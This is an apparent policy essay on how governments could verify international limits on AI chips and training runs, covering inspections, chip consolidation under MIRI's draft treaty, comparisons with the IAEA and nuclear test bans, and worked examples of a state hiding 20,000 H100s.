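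The two states would jointly build and guard this data center, preferably in a neutral country. If the automatic tests gave an unclear result, the parties could let a human assessor inside the data center examine selected data and report only a single yes or no. The assessor would know secrets afterwards, so Harack and colleagues suggest restrictions such as a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for some years.

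They think that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years, because designers would have to add them to new chips, which would then have to replace much of the old stock. A crash program could make a small number of key data centers verifiable in about one year, and a system that covered more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. These periods start only when governments commit to the work, so they are of little use for predicting when a system would be ready.

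The trusted data center doesn't exist yet, and Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can build one that is secure enough. Construction could start immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, so their estimate of one to three years is best read as optimistic.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification to reduce dependence on any one device. The layers are security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. A cheating state would have to deceive all six, and because they have different weaknesses, a method that defeats one may not work on another. For example, exploiting a flaw in a chip wouldn't help the state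 silence a whistleblower.

The three layers that rely on people could begin with relatively little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress. The unfinished work includes openly vetted security designs, which chipmakers would then have to adopt, and software that can determine from network traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared work. Engineers must also find or build suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof server cases.

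The two studies differ on how much whistleblowers can contribute. Baker and colleagues count them as a full layer of verification. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programs are useful in open settings such as academic research, but not for militaries or secret government projects. The second view seems safer for an agreement between the United States and China, because either state could staff a secret project with loyal people. Whistleblowing would also favor China, because only American engineers could take a secret to newspapers and courts.

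### What location alone requires

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. One is to make sure that no state has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The other three concern what declared chips are doing: whether the owner reported their work correctly, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the owner left out any large jobs. An agreement that covers only location can skip these three tasks, which require most of the verification technology that doesn't exist yet.

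| Part of the system | For checking location | For checking use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, identifiers and notices | Necessary | Necessary | Could start now |
| Counts by inspectors, seals and cameras | Necessary | Necessary | Could start now |
| Satellites, interviews and challenge inspections | Necessary for hidden chips | Necessary for hidden chips | Could start now, but weak for small sites |
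| Location attestation | Useful, saves visits | Not enough | Not secure against a state |
| Network taps and power sensors | Unnecessary | Central in most designs | Needs development |
| Jointly trusted data center | Unnecessary | Central in Harack and colleagues' design | Not built |

The two countries could therefore begin by monitoring where chips are and add checks on their use later. In the meantime, each would know roughly how much computing power the other had and would notice a rapid buildup, but wouldn't know what the chips were doing. This would still be useful, because a state needs to know how many chips its rival has to judge whether the rival is secretly training a large model.

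### Military sites

Militaries will use AI chips too, and they won't want a rival to know where all of them are. One option is to exempt a fixed number from inspection. Suppose each side could keep 20,000 H100s uninspected. At half their rated speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, so the exemption would make it pointless to limit training runs to that size. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about four months. An exemption therefore works only with a fairly loose agreement.

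Harack and colleagues suggest a way to monitor military chips without learning where they are. Technicians from both sides would inspect a small data center inside a shipping container, fit it with sensors and seal it. Its owner could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending signed messages to show that nobody had opened it, and the owner would route them through its own network to hide where they came from. If the messages stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

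The sensors could reveal where the containers are. A rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and note exactly when each container's sensors registered it. By repeating this from a few different places, it could work out the containers' locations. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

Repairs are also difficult because nobody can open a sealed container without breaking the arrangement. At the rate Meta reported when it trained Llama 3, a container with 100 chips would have an interruption about every three weeks. Spare chips could cover many of these. A container is therefore practical for running finished models, where one failed chip doesn't stop the rest, but less so for training large ones.

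That fits an arrangement Harack and colleagues describe, in which states train models only in large data centers at known addresses and use containers only to run them. If one side broke the agreement, the other could attack its training sites, but the violator's military would keep most of the computing power it needed for fighting. Both sides would then have less to gain from striking first.

Harack and colleagues also advise governments, even before any negotiations, not to put AI data centers next to advanced weapons or weapons factories. An inspector who visits a cluster on a missile base will also see the base, and moving the cluster later would be slow and expensive.

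### Chips in third countries

American companies own chips in many countries, and Chinese companies rent large numbers in Southeast Asia. If an agreement covered only chips on the two states' own territory, either could avoid it by building abroad.

The INF Treaty also had to provide for inspections in third countries, because the United States kept missiles in Western Europe. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands signed an agreement with the United States that let Soviet inspectors onto bases in their countries. American inspectors visited Soviet missile sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Those hosts all had close military ties to one of the two powers. But Malaysia or the UAE would have less reason to admit Chinese inspectors to an American company's data center, or American inspectors to a Chinese company's. The United States could make access for both sides'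 inspectors a condition of its chip licenses, but a host might object that two foreign powers were policing its industry.

The parties would also have to decide which chips each must declare. Suppose a Singaporean company has 50,000 chips in Malaysia and rents 30,000 to a Chinese developer and 20,000 to an American one. If China and the United States each declare only the chips their companies own, neither declares any of these. If they declare the chips their companies use, the agreement covers all 50,000, but the numbers change whenever a company signs a new rental contract. A workable rule might cover owned chips plus rentals above a certain size and length. Inspectors would then need access to contracts as well as buildings.

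Daley treats a two-party agreement as a simplification and says a real one would depend on the states that host chips and cloud services. Countries that stayed outside it could also build their own clusters.

### The argument from the nuclear test ban

A discouraging precedent comes from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious events. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved these differences.

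Three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and no seismologist could have said which was right. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a state could weaken the seismic signal by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was and what would happen if the state got caught.

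A chip agreement would invite similar arguments. Someone could always suggest another possible hidden site, such as a mine containing 10,000 H100s. Negotiators would never sign an agreement if they first had to rule out every such site.

Even so, the two countries reached a useful agreement that year, the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and they ratified that limit in 1990, after scientists from each had measured an explosion at the other's test site. So they started with limits they could verify from outside and allowed closer checks later.

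A partial chip agreement could begin with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, which are very hard to hide. The two sides could declare these sites, admit a few inspectors and gain experience before negotiating over warehouses. Joint technical work could begin even earlier. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that a later test-ban treaty adopted. He adds that there wouldn't be that much time with AI.

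A partial agreement leaves a loophole that states tend to use. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground testing, and nearly all of those later tests were underground. A limit on very large clusters would likewise encourage smaller ones. The parties could accept a partial agreement for a while, but they would need a schedule for lowering the limit as training required fewer chips.

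### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China about the risks and benefits of AI, and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the next exchange was due by November. The document's passages about the dialogue mention neither chips nor inspections.

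Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

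The two governments have treated chips as a trade dispute. Beijing objected to the American rule of November 16 on remote access and threatened countermeasures. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump did not mention AI chips in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting omitted them. There is no public sign that either government has proposed to exchange data on chip locations or to admit the other's inspectors.

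The incident channel could still become useful for monitoring. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange messages, and these soon carried the notices that the INF Treaty required. If American and Chinese officials get used to reporting AI incidents to each other, they could later use the same channel to report large movements of chips.

Daley expects reciprocal monitoring to appeal to both sides only if neither believes that a small lead will last. A country that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rival. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

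## Universal inspection and the consolidation of chips

A deal between the United States and China would leave every other country free to build large clusters. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under universal inspection, all or nearly all states would therefore declare their large clusters and admit inspectors from a common body.

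The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most detailed plan for bringing nearly all chips under inspection. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they expect it would cause human extinction. Readers who don't share that fear will find parts of the draft excessive. Scher and colleagues published the latest version in conference proceedings in July 2026, and they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

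### The draft's rules for chips

An earlier version, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, put a new international agency in charge. *Article VII* of that version gave the agency its own facility for rerunning declared computations. The current draft gives most of the power to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body under the Council keeps the records and coordinates inspections.

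Each member state has 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Two servers with eight H100s each may stay where they are, but a third in the same building makes the group a covered cluster. The state must also give the technical body a register of the chips in these clusters, with their locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days.

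The facilities have to be within reach of inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest a limit of 12 hours' travel from an airport with scheduled international flights. This would rule out some remote sites, but 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could still complete a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. The draft therefore also requires continuous monitoring at each site, for example by resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the technical body can't tell whether chips are doing something forbidden, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

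Moving AI chips, even within one country, requires 14 days' notice and prior approval. Broken chips count as working until they are destroyed under supervision. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and the Council can limit yearly production to prevent states from stockpiling chips before withdrawing.

The draft also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The host has to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime other states' officials may watch it and search vehicles that leave. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the authors modeled this procedure, has the opposite rule. There an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. (No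 state has ever requested one.)

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the two powers gather their own intelligence and giving both of them everything the technical body learns. That helps each side form suspicions about the other, but it doesn't get inspectors into a suspected site. It would be better to let each Council member order a fixed number of inspections without the others' approval.

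### What moves and what stays

Under consolidation, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and remain privately owned once technicians had installed seals and monitoring equipment. Their owners could keep running existing AI models for customers. A site would have to give up its chips only if inspectors couldn't secure it.

Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move. A university with 40 H100s in a basement would send them to a larger facility and use them over the internet, as customers of cloud companies already do. It could keep ownership of the chips or sell them to the government. Scher and colleagues also suggest subsidized electricity for owners who cooperate. If owners refuse, the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation.

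Moving chips from small clusters into large facilities greatly reduces inspection work. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s in clusters of 100. Inspectors who visited each site monthly would make 12,000 visits a year. If the same chips were in ten facilities of 10,000, inspectors would make 120. The technical body can order a country to consolidate further if its chips remain in too many places to monitor.

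The draft is inconsistent about how quickly all this has to happen. Its main text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but an appendix sets a slower schedule, under which monitoring begins on these dates:

| Size of cluster | Deadline in the appendix |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Year 2 |

The appendix is more realistic, since someone may have to build space for the chips that move. Most chips are in large clusters, so monitors would cover the majority within days. But owners of small clusters would have up to two years to hide their chips.

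Consolidation may also be temporary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away. Once technicians had replaced the old chips or added the new security hardware to them, owners could keep small clusters on their own premises.

### Limiting breakout

Breakout is a rush to build a banned system before others can respond. Consolidation doesn't slow the chips down. If a state expelled the inspectors from facilities that held a million H100s, the chips would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 34 minutes at half their rated speed. They could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, in less than 12 days.

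What consolidation changes is how soon other states find out and what they can do about it. Breakout succeeds if

time to build the banned system < time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

If a state uses chips in declared facilities to build a prohibited AI system, other states notice within hours, because the cameras stop transmitting and the inspectors report it. They also know which buildings to disable. They may not notice a system built with chips in unknown buildings until it is finished. Scher and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to try to build such a system if it expects others to disable its chips in time.

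The technical body can also gain time by restricting what the chips can do. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If a facility has only slow cables, a state that seized it would have to rewire it before training anything large. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave these out of the draft's basic requirements.

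Destroying the chips and the factories would gain far more time, because a state might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reject this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think monitoring will work. Keeping the chips and factories makes the agreement easier to accept, but it would then succeed only if governments could decide within days to act against a violator, which might be a nuclear power.

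A state that wants to leave has to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them unusable. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do that, so this rule too depends on the threat of action by others. Militaries would also object to consolidation, because an enemy that knows where all of a country's large clusters are can destroy them in an ordinary war as well.

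### Why the limit is 16 chips

At half the rated speed for 16-bit operations, a cluster of 16 H100s needs

10^24 / (16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 126 million seconds,

or about four years, to reach the draft's ban. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume the faster 8-bit operations. Either would be a long time to run an illegal project undetected.

The draft also requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can reach that in one or two weeks, so their owner could easily break this rule in secret. The authors accept the risk because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. They also wanted a chip limit that hobbyists wouldn't cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They considered a limit of eight chips, which might become necessary later, but such small clusters are even harder to find.

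One critic objected that a limit of 16 H100s seems a bit too low and suggested 64. By the critic's calculation, 16 H100s running at half speed would take about 1,980 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and models trained at that scale haven't caused a catastrophe. Even if algorithms became ten times better, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years to produce a model as capable as today's best.

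One reply is that algorithms may improve by much more than a factor of ten. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in less than six years, because 3^5.7 is about 500. Sixteen H100s could then train it in two to four years. The draft bans research that would lead to such improvements, but such a ban is hard to enforce, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

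A violator can also link clusters. A training run that would take one site with 16 H100s 1,980 years would take a thousand such sites about two years, if the slow connections between them did not delay it. If the limit were 64 H100s per site, the violator would need only 250 sites, and fewer people would know about the project.

The critic is right that a single cluster of 16 chips won't produce a frontier model soon, but 64 H100s could pass the draft's 10^24 limit in six months to a year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the ban should start at 10^24. Anyone who would allow models as large as those of 2025 can accept bigger unmonitored clusters, at least until algorithms improve.

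### Other global proposals

Three other proposals would limit AI development worldwide: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The first describes a "pause button" that combines technical limits on chips, ways to trace them and an authority with the power to halt training. The table compares the three with MIRI's draft, using the summary by Koopmanschap and Barten. "Yes" means that a proposal contains at least one measure of that kind, strong or weak.

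| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Training runs licensed or monitored above | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Clusters banned above | No ban | No figure | About 10,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |
| Clusters licensed or monitored above | 16 H100s | No figure | About 100 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |
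| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Challenge inspections | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chip registry | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite searches for hidden clusters | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Consolidation | Yes | No | No | No |

The proposals differ most in how many existing AI models they would have prevented. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed the largest training runs of 2025, while a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have prevented dozens of existing models.

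Under Aguirre's limits, the largest licensed cluster, with 100,000 H100s, could complete a banned run of 10^27 FLOP in less than eight months at half speed. The largest cluster Miotti and colleagues would allow would need more than six years. Aguirre would rely on technology to prevent such a run, including cryptographic proof of what a cluster has trained, limits on connections between chips, and remote shutoff. Today's chips probably aren't secure enough to make this work against a determined state that owns them, and without inspectors nobody would be there to notice tampering.

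The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its inspectors would have strong powers, including challenge inspections, and would track new chips from production. But without a registry or satellite searches, they would have little information about where older chips are.

### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

People who propose universal inspection often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must let the agency check that they aren't turning civilian nuclear material into bombs.

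Each state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and then reports changes. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's records, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world.

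The agency decides how intensively to inspect using a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. Its timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing, depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
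| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

For its first decades, the agency mainly checked what states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, part of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states must report much more, including uranium mining, some research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit places outside the usual inspection points, generally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already working at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of undeclared work.

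The IAEA does all this with only about 2,500 employees, roughly 300 of them inspectors, and a regular budget of around €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to these checks. It can't punish anyone. If its 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its commitments, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it declared. The agency demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states had failed to stop the program in the fourteen years between the inspectors' finding and the test.

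### Where the comparison with chips fails

Chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material in that inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements of plutonium have a margin of error. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error.

The comparison works less well for the significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium will always be about enough for a bomb, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. A violator would need about 770 H100s, running at half their peak speed, to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, about 85 would be enough two years later. An agency for chips would have to revise its basic unit constantly,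 and members would argue over each revision.

A state can also borrow chips, train a model on them, and return them all before the next inspection. It can't do the same with plutonium, which has to stay in the bomb. This is why MIRI's draft requires continuous monitoring, while the IAEA can leave many sites unvisited for months.

Chip inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust samples that nuclear inspectors take. Enriching uranium scatters particles that can remain in a building for years, and samples have exposed undeclared work long after it ended. A cluster of AI chips leaves no comparable chemical trace in a room after it is removed, though the room's power lines and cooling equipment may show that it was there.

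The largest difference is who has to accept inspections. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes, including the United States and China, keep their weapons and let the IAEA inspect only some civilian sites they offer. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out the two countries with the most chips. The IAEA's record is therefore good evidence that over a hundred states will admit international inspectors, but it is weak evidence about whether the United States and China would open their most important facilities.

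### Sovereignty and concentrated power

The draft would limit what governments can do at home. The US government couldn't move a cluster from Texas to Ohio without approval from a body that China helps control. Foreign inspectors would work in private data centers every day, and intelligence agencies would have to accept some checks on their clusters.

Scher and colleagues reply that states have accepted intrusive checks on missiles, chemicals and nuclear material. They would also adapt the checks to each site, so that a military cluster could have more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. This answers part of the objection, but lighter checks at military sites would also make it easier for a state to cheat there. Whether the loss of sovereignty is worthwhile depends mainly on how dangerous advanced AI is. A government may tolerate the terms if it sees AI as a threat to human survival,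 but not if it sees AI as a valuable industry.

Another objection is that the agreement concentrates power in two governments. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and their changes would bind all other members. The technical body would also have to give both governments all the information it received, including, for example, Brazil's register of clusters. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a conference every three years, but they couldn't outvote the Council.

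The paper defends this on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that a small Council can act faster. The Council could admit more members later. Speed matters when a limit may become outdated within a year, but a state has more reason to report honestly to an organization in which it has a vote. The earlier draft's international agency might have been slower, but smaller states would probably have trusted it more.

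Governments could also misuse the system at home, because it centralizes AI hardware and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that, without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence and perhaps ten people or fewer would control it, which they consider a far greater threat to freedom. Their argument persuades only those who expect superintelligence soon, and it doesn't prevent a government from using lists of researchers against its critics. To prevent such misuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, though the draft leaves most of the details open.

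### Unequal burdens and cost

Most countries have few AI chips or none. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) found 101 cloud regions, each a group of data centers near one city, where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. China had 27 and the United States 22, while the other 52 were spread over 28 countries and territories. The most powerful chip at the time, the H100, was available only in the United States and the Netherlands. The count left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and didn't show how many chips each region had. Experts the researchers interviewed thought better data would make the American lead look larger.

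A country without large clusters would have little for inspectors to see, but it would still have to ban certain research, control its trade in chips and accept challenge inspections. It might also lose the chance to catch up, because it would need approval to import AI chips and the Council's unanimous consent to import chipmaking machines. As Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, states that host chips are in a better position to impose their own rules on AI. Consolidation could deepen this inequality if small clusters were moved to foreign facilities.

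The usual reply is that such states get something in return. Under the NPT, countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Scher and colleagues likewise propose giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Many states have complained that the nuclear powers didn't meet their obligations under the NPT. An AI agreement would be more attractive if it guaranteed poorer members a fixed amount of computing time, which the technical body could measure.

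Inspection itself would be fairly cheap. If consolidation left 1,000 declared sites in the world and each needed ten inspectors to cover all shifts, the work would take 10,000 inspectors, more than thirty times as many as the IAEA has. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2 billion a year, while 20 million H100s at 2025 prices would cost about $600 billion. The draft makes Council members pay for the regular budget, so poorer states wouldn't have to fund the technical body, but they would also have no say over its spending.

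Restrictions on AI would cost far more than the inspectors would. Companies would lose much of the value of planned models, and Scher and colleagues expect losses in financial markets. A universal agreement limited to locating chips would avoid most of these losses, because developers could still train any model they wanted.

### States that refuse to join

Some states will probably stay out of any agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues would deny nonmembers AI chips and the equipment to make them. Ordinary processors made with 28-nanometer or more advanced technology, including the main chips in phones and laptops, would also need authorization. Few governments could accept losing those for long, so the threat might persuade reluctant states to join. Cutting off the chips would also hurt people who have no influence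 over their government's AI policy.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its joining as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

A nonmember might still build a large cluster from chips it already had or smuggled in. The draft calls for sanctions first, and then allows members to sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the facility as a last resort. The draft justifies this as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many states would dispute that reading, because the article refers to an armed attack and training a model isn't one.

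Force would be most plausible against a small country with one large data center, and much less plausible against a nuclear power. An attack on a building wrongly believed to hold a cluster could start a war, so members would need strong evidence of what was inside before acting. Because a state outside the agreement has no duty to let inspectors in, members would have to rely on satellites and spies, which work best for large sites.

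## Choosing a level, with one violation tested at each

The five levels are easier to compare when the same violation happens under each. Suppose a government has a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to China. It declares 980,000 and runs the other 20,000 in a secret building. The building draws about 20 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb.

If the hidden chips run at 40% of their rated speed, they deliver

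20,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

They can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours and one of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training from 10^24 FLOP upward.

### Finding the chips in time

Suppose other states have a chance *q* of discovering the building in any given year. Their chance of discovering it within *t* years is then

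1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*.

| Chance of discovery per year | During the 35-hour run | During the 145-day run | During a year of construction and the 145-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 8% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 24% | 62% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 60% | 96% |

Almost nobody would catch the short run while it was under way. Monitors have to find the chips earlier, while workers are still constructing the building and installing the cooling. After the run, the government already has its model, but finding the chips is still useful because they could be used again.

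The run times are calculated, and changing the assumptions behind them hardly affects the conclusion. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit operations at half the rated speed, which would shorten the 35 hours to 14, but inspectors would still be too late. The yearly chance of discovery is a judgment that matters a great deal. Raising it from 20% to 90% makes discovery during the long run about seven times as likely, and there is too little public information to say which figure is closer to the truth.

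### The same violation at each level

At every level, other states can protest, publish their evidence, deny visas and stop selling chips to the violator, unless another treaty forbids it. They can't lawfully use force except in self-defense or with the UN Security Council's authorization. The levels differ in who has evidence and in what the violator has agreed to in advance.

Under national-only monitoring, the government hiding the building also employs the officials who are supposed to find it. This level would work well if a company were hiding the chips from an honest government. Other states have only their own intelligence to rely on. Their analysts could probably recognize an undisguised 20-megawatt site in satellite images, but they would need a reason to look at that particular building. They might find it during construction, years later or never. Even if they found it, their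 governments could demand little, because a government that volunteers a false figure may not have broken any agreement.

Under supplier-led monitoring, the government bought its chips abroad, and the supplier has its own record of all one million. Inspectors who pick chips from the buyer's declaration will find every one in place, but 2% of the chips in the supplier's sales records are missing. If inspectors pick from those records instead, 150 random checks in different servers give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The checks could take a few weeks once the host admits the inspectors, which is soon enough to interrupt the long run. The supplier could then refuse further licenses, but it couldn't search the country for the missing chips, and it would have no sales records for chips the country had made itself. Nobody has a right to check the supplier state's own chips if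 it is the violator.

In a bloc with a shared registry, the other members could notice that 20,000 chips had left a factory and never arrived. If the registry raises an alarm after 60 days, they would learn of the gap before the long training run ended. But chips bought before the registry began would raise no alarm, so members would have to find them through company records, audits or electricity data. If the bloc's rules allow it, members could suspend deliveries, spare parts and maintenance, which would hurt the violator more than a single supplier's refusal would. Allies may hesitate, though, to do this to a member they depend on for defense.

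Under reciprocal inspection, the rival can check the 980,000 declared chips as often as the treaty allows and find nothing wrong. To find the undeclared chips, it needs a challenge inspection of the building that holds them. Suppose it is allowed five of these a year, and its intelligence agencies have a list of 50 equally suspicious buildings that includes the right one. Five inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it, or 50% if better intelligence cut the list to ten. With a timetable like that of the missile treaties, inspectors could be inside within a day or two of the request, but compiling the list might take months or years. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chips had computed, because having undeclared chips would itself break the treaty.

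The rival could take its findings to the joint commission. If that failed, it could suspend or end the agreement, which the law of treaties allows after a serious breach. This is a poor remedy, because the rival would lose its right to inspect the 980,000 chips it can now check. It would probably do better to demand that the other side move the hidden chips to a declared site, and to threaten suspension only if the other side refused.

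Universal inspection makes the most evidence available. Scher and colleagues used their own judgment to rate eleven ways of finding clusters, and rated seven very useful to foreign inspectors looking for 10,000 H100-equivalents: mandatory reports, supply chain records, inspections, satellite or aerial images, electricity data, black market monitoring and whistleblowers. Under their schedule, international teams would also investigate sites with unusually high power use, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants, between the tenth and hundredth day. The teams might visit a 20-megawatt building in that period if it used the public grid and they set their power threshold low enough.

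Members' next options depend partly on who the violator is, because the United States and China can each block an inspection of its own building. Force is the draft's last resort, and a member that uses it must publish its targets and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action. Those promises might prevent a wider war, but they don't settle whether the strike was lawful under the UN Charter.

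### Fewer chips, another country and a state outside the agreement

| Level | 1,000 hidden chips | 20,000 chips in a third country | 20,000 chips in a state outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-only | Foreign intelligence would probably miss them | The host's own regulator could find them and close the site | Only foreign intelligence could find them |
| Supplier-led | About 3,000 checks against sales records | Covered if the supplier's license terms apply there | The supplier can refuse further chips |
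| Bloc | The registry shows a gap if the chips are new | Covered if the host is a member | Members can jointly refuse chips and equipment |
| Reciprocal | Inspectors would need an informant or a very good lead | Covered only if the host admits both rivals' inspectors | The two rivals can apply pressure together |
| Universal | Records and whistleblowers may help, satellites much less | The host has to declare the cluster, whoever owns it | Members can cut off trade, and the draft also allows force |

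A thousand chips draw about one megawatt, so they are much harder to find than 20,000. They are also much less useful for training a large model, because at 40% of their rated speed they need 29 days for 10^24 FLOP and eight years for 10^26. An agreement that only needs to prevent runs of 10^26 FLOP can tolerate a few such sites if they work separately, but an agreement that bans runs of 10^24 FLOP can't.

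Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large training runs would push violators to spread training over many sites. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that the sites in one such run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent traffic is harder to recognize as training.

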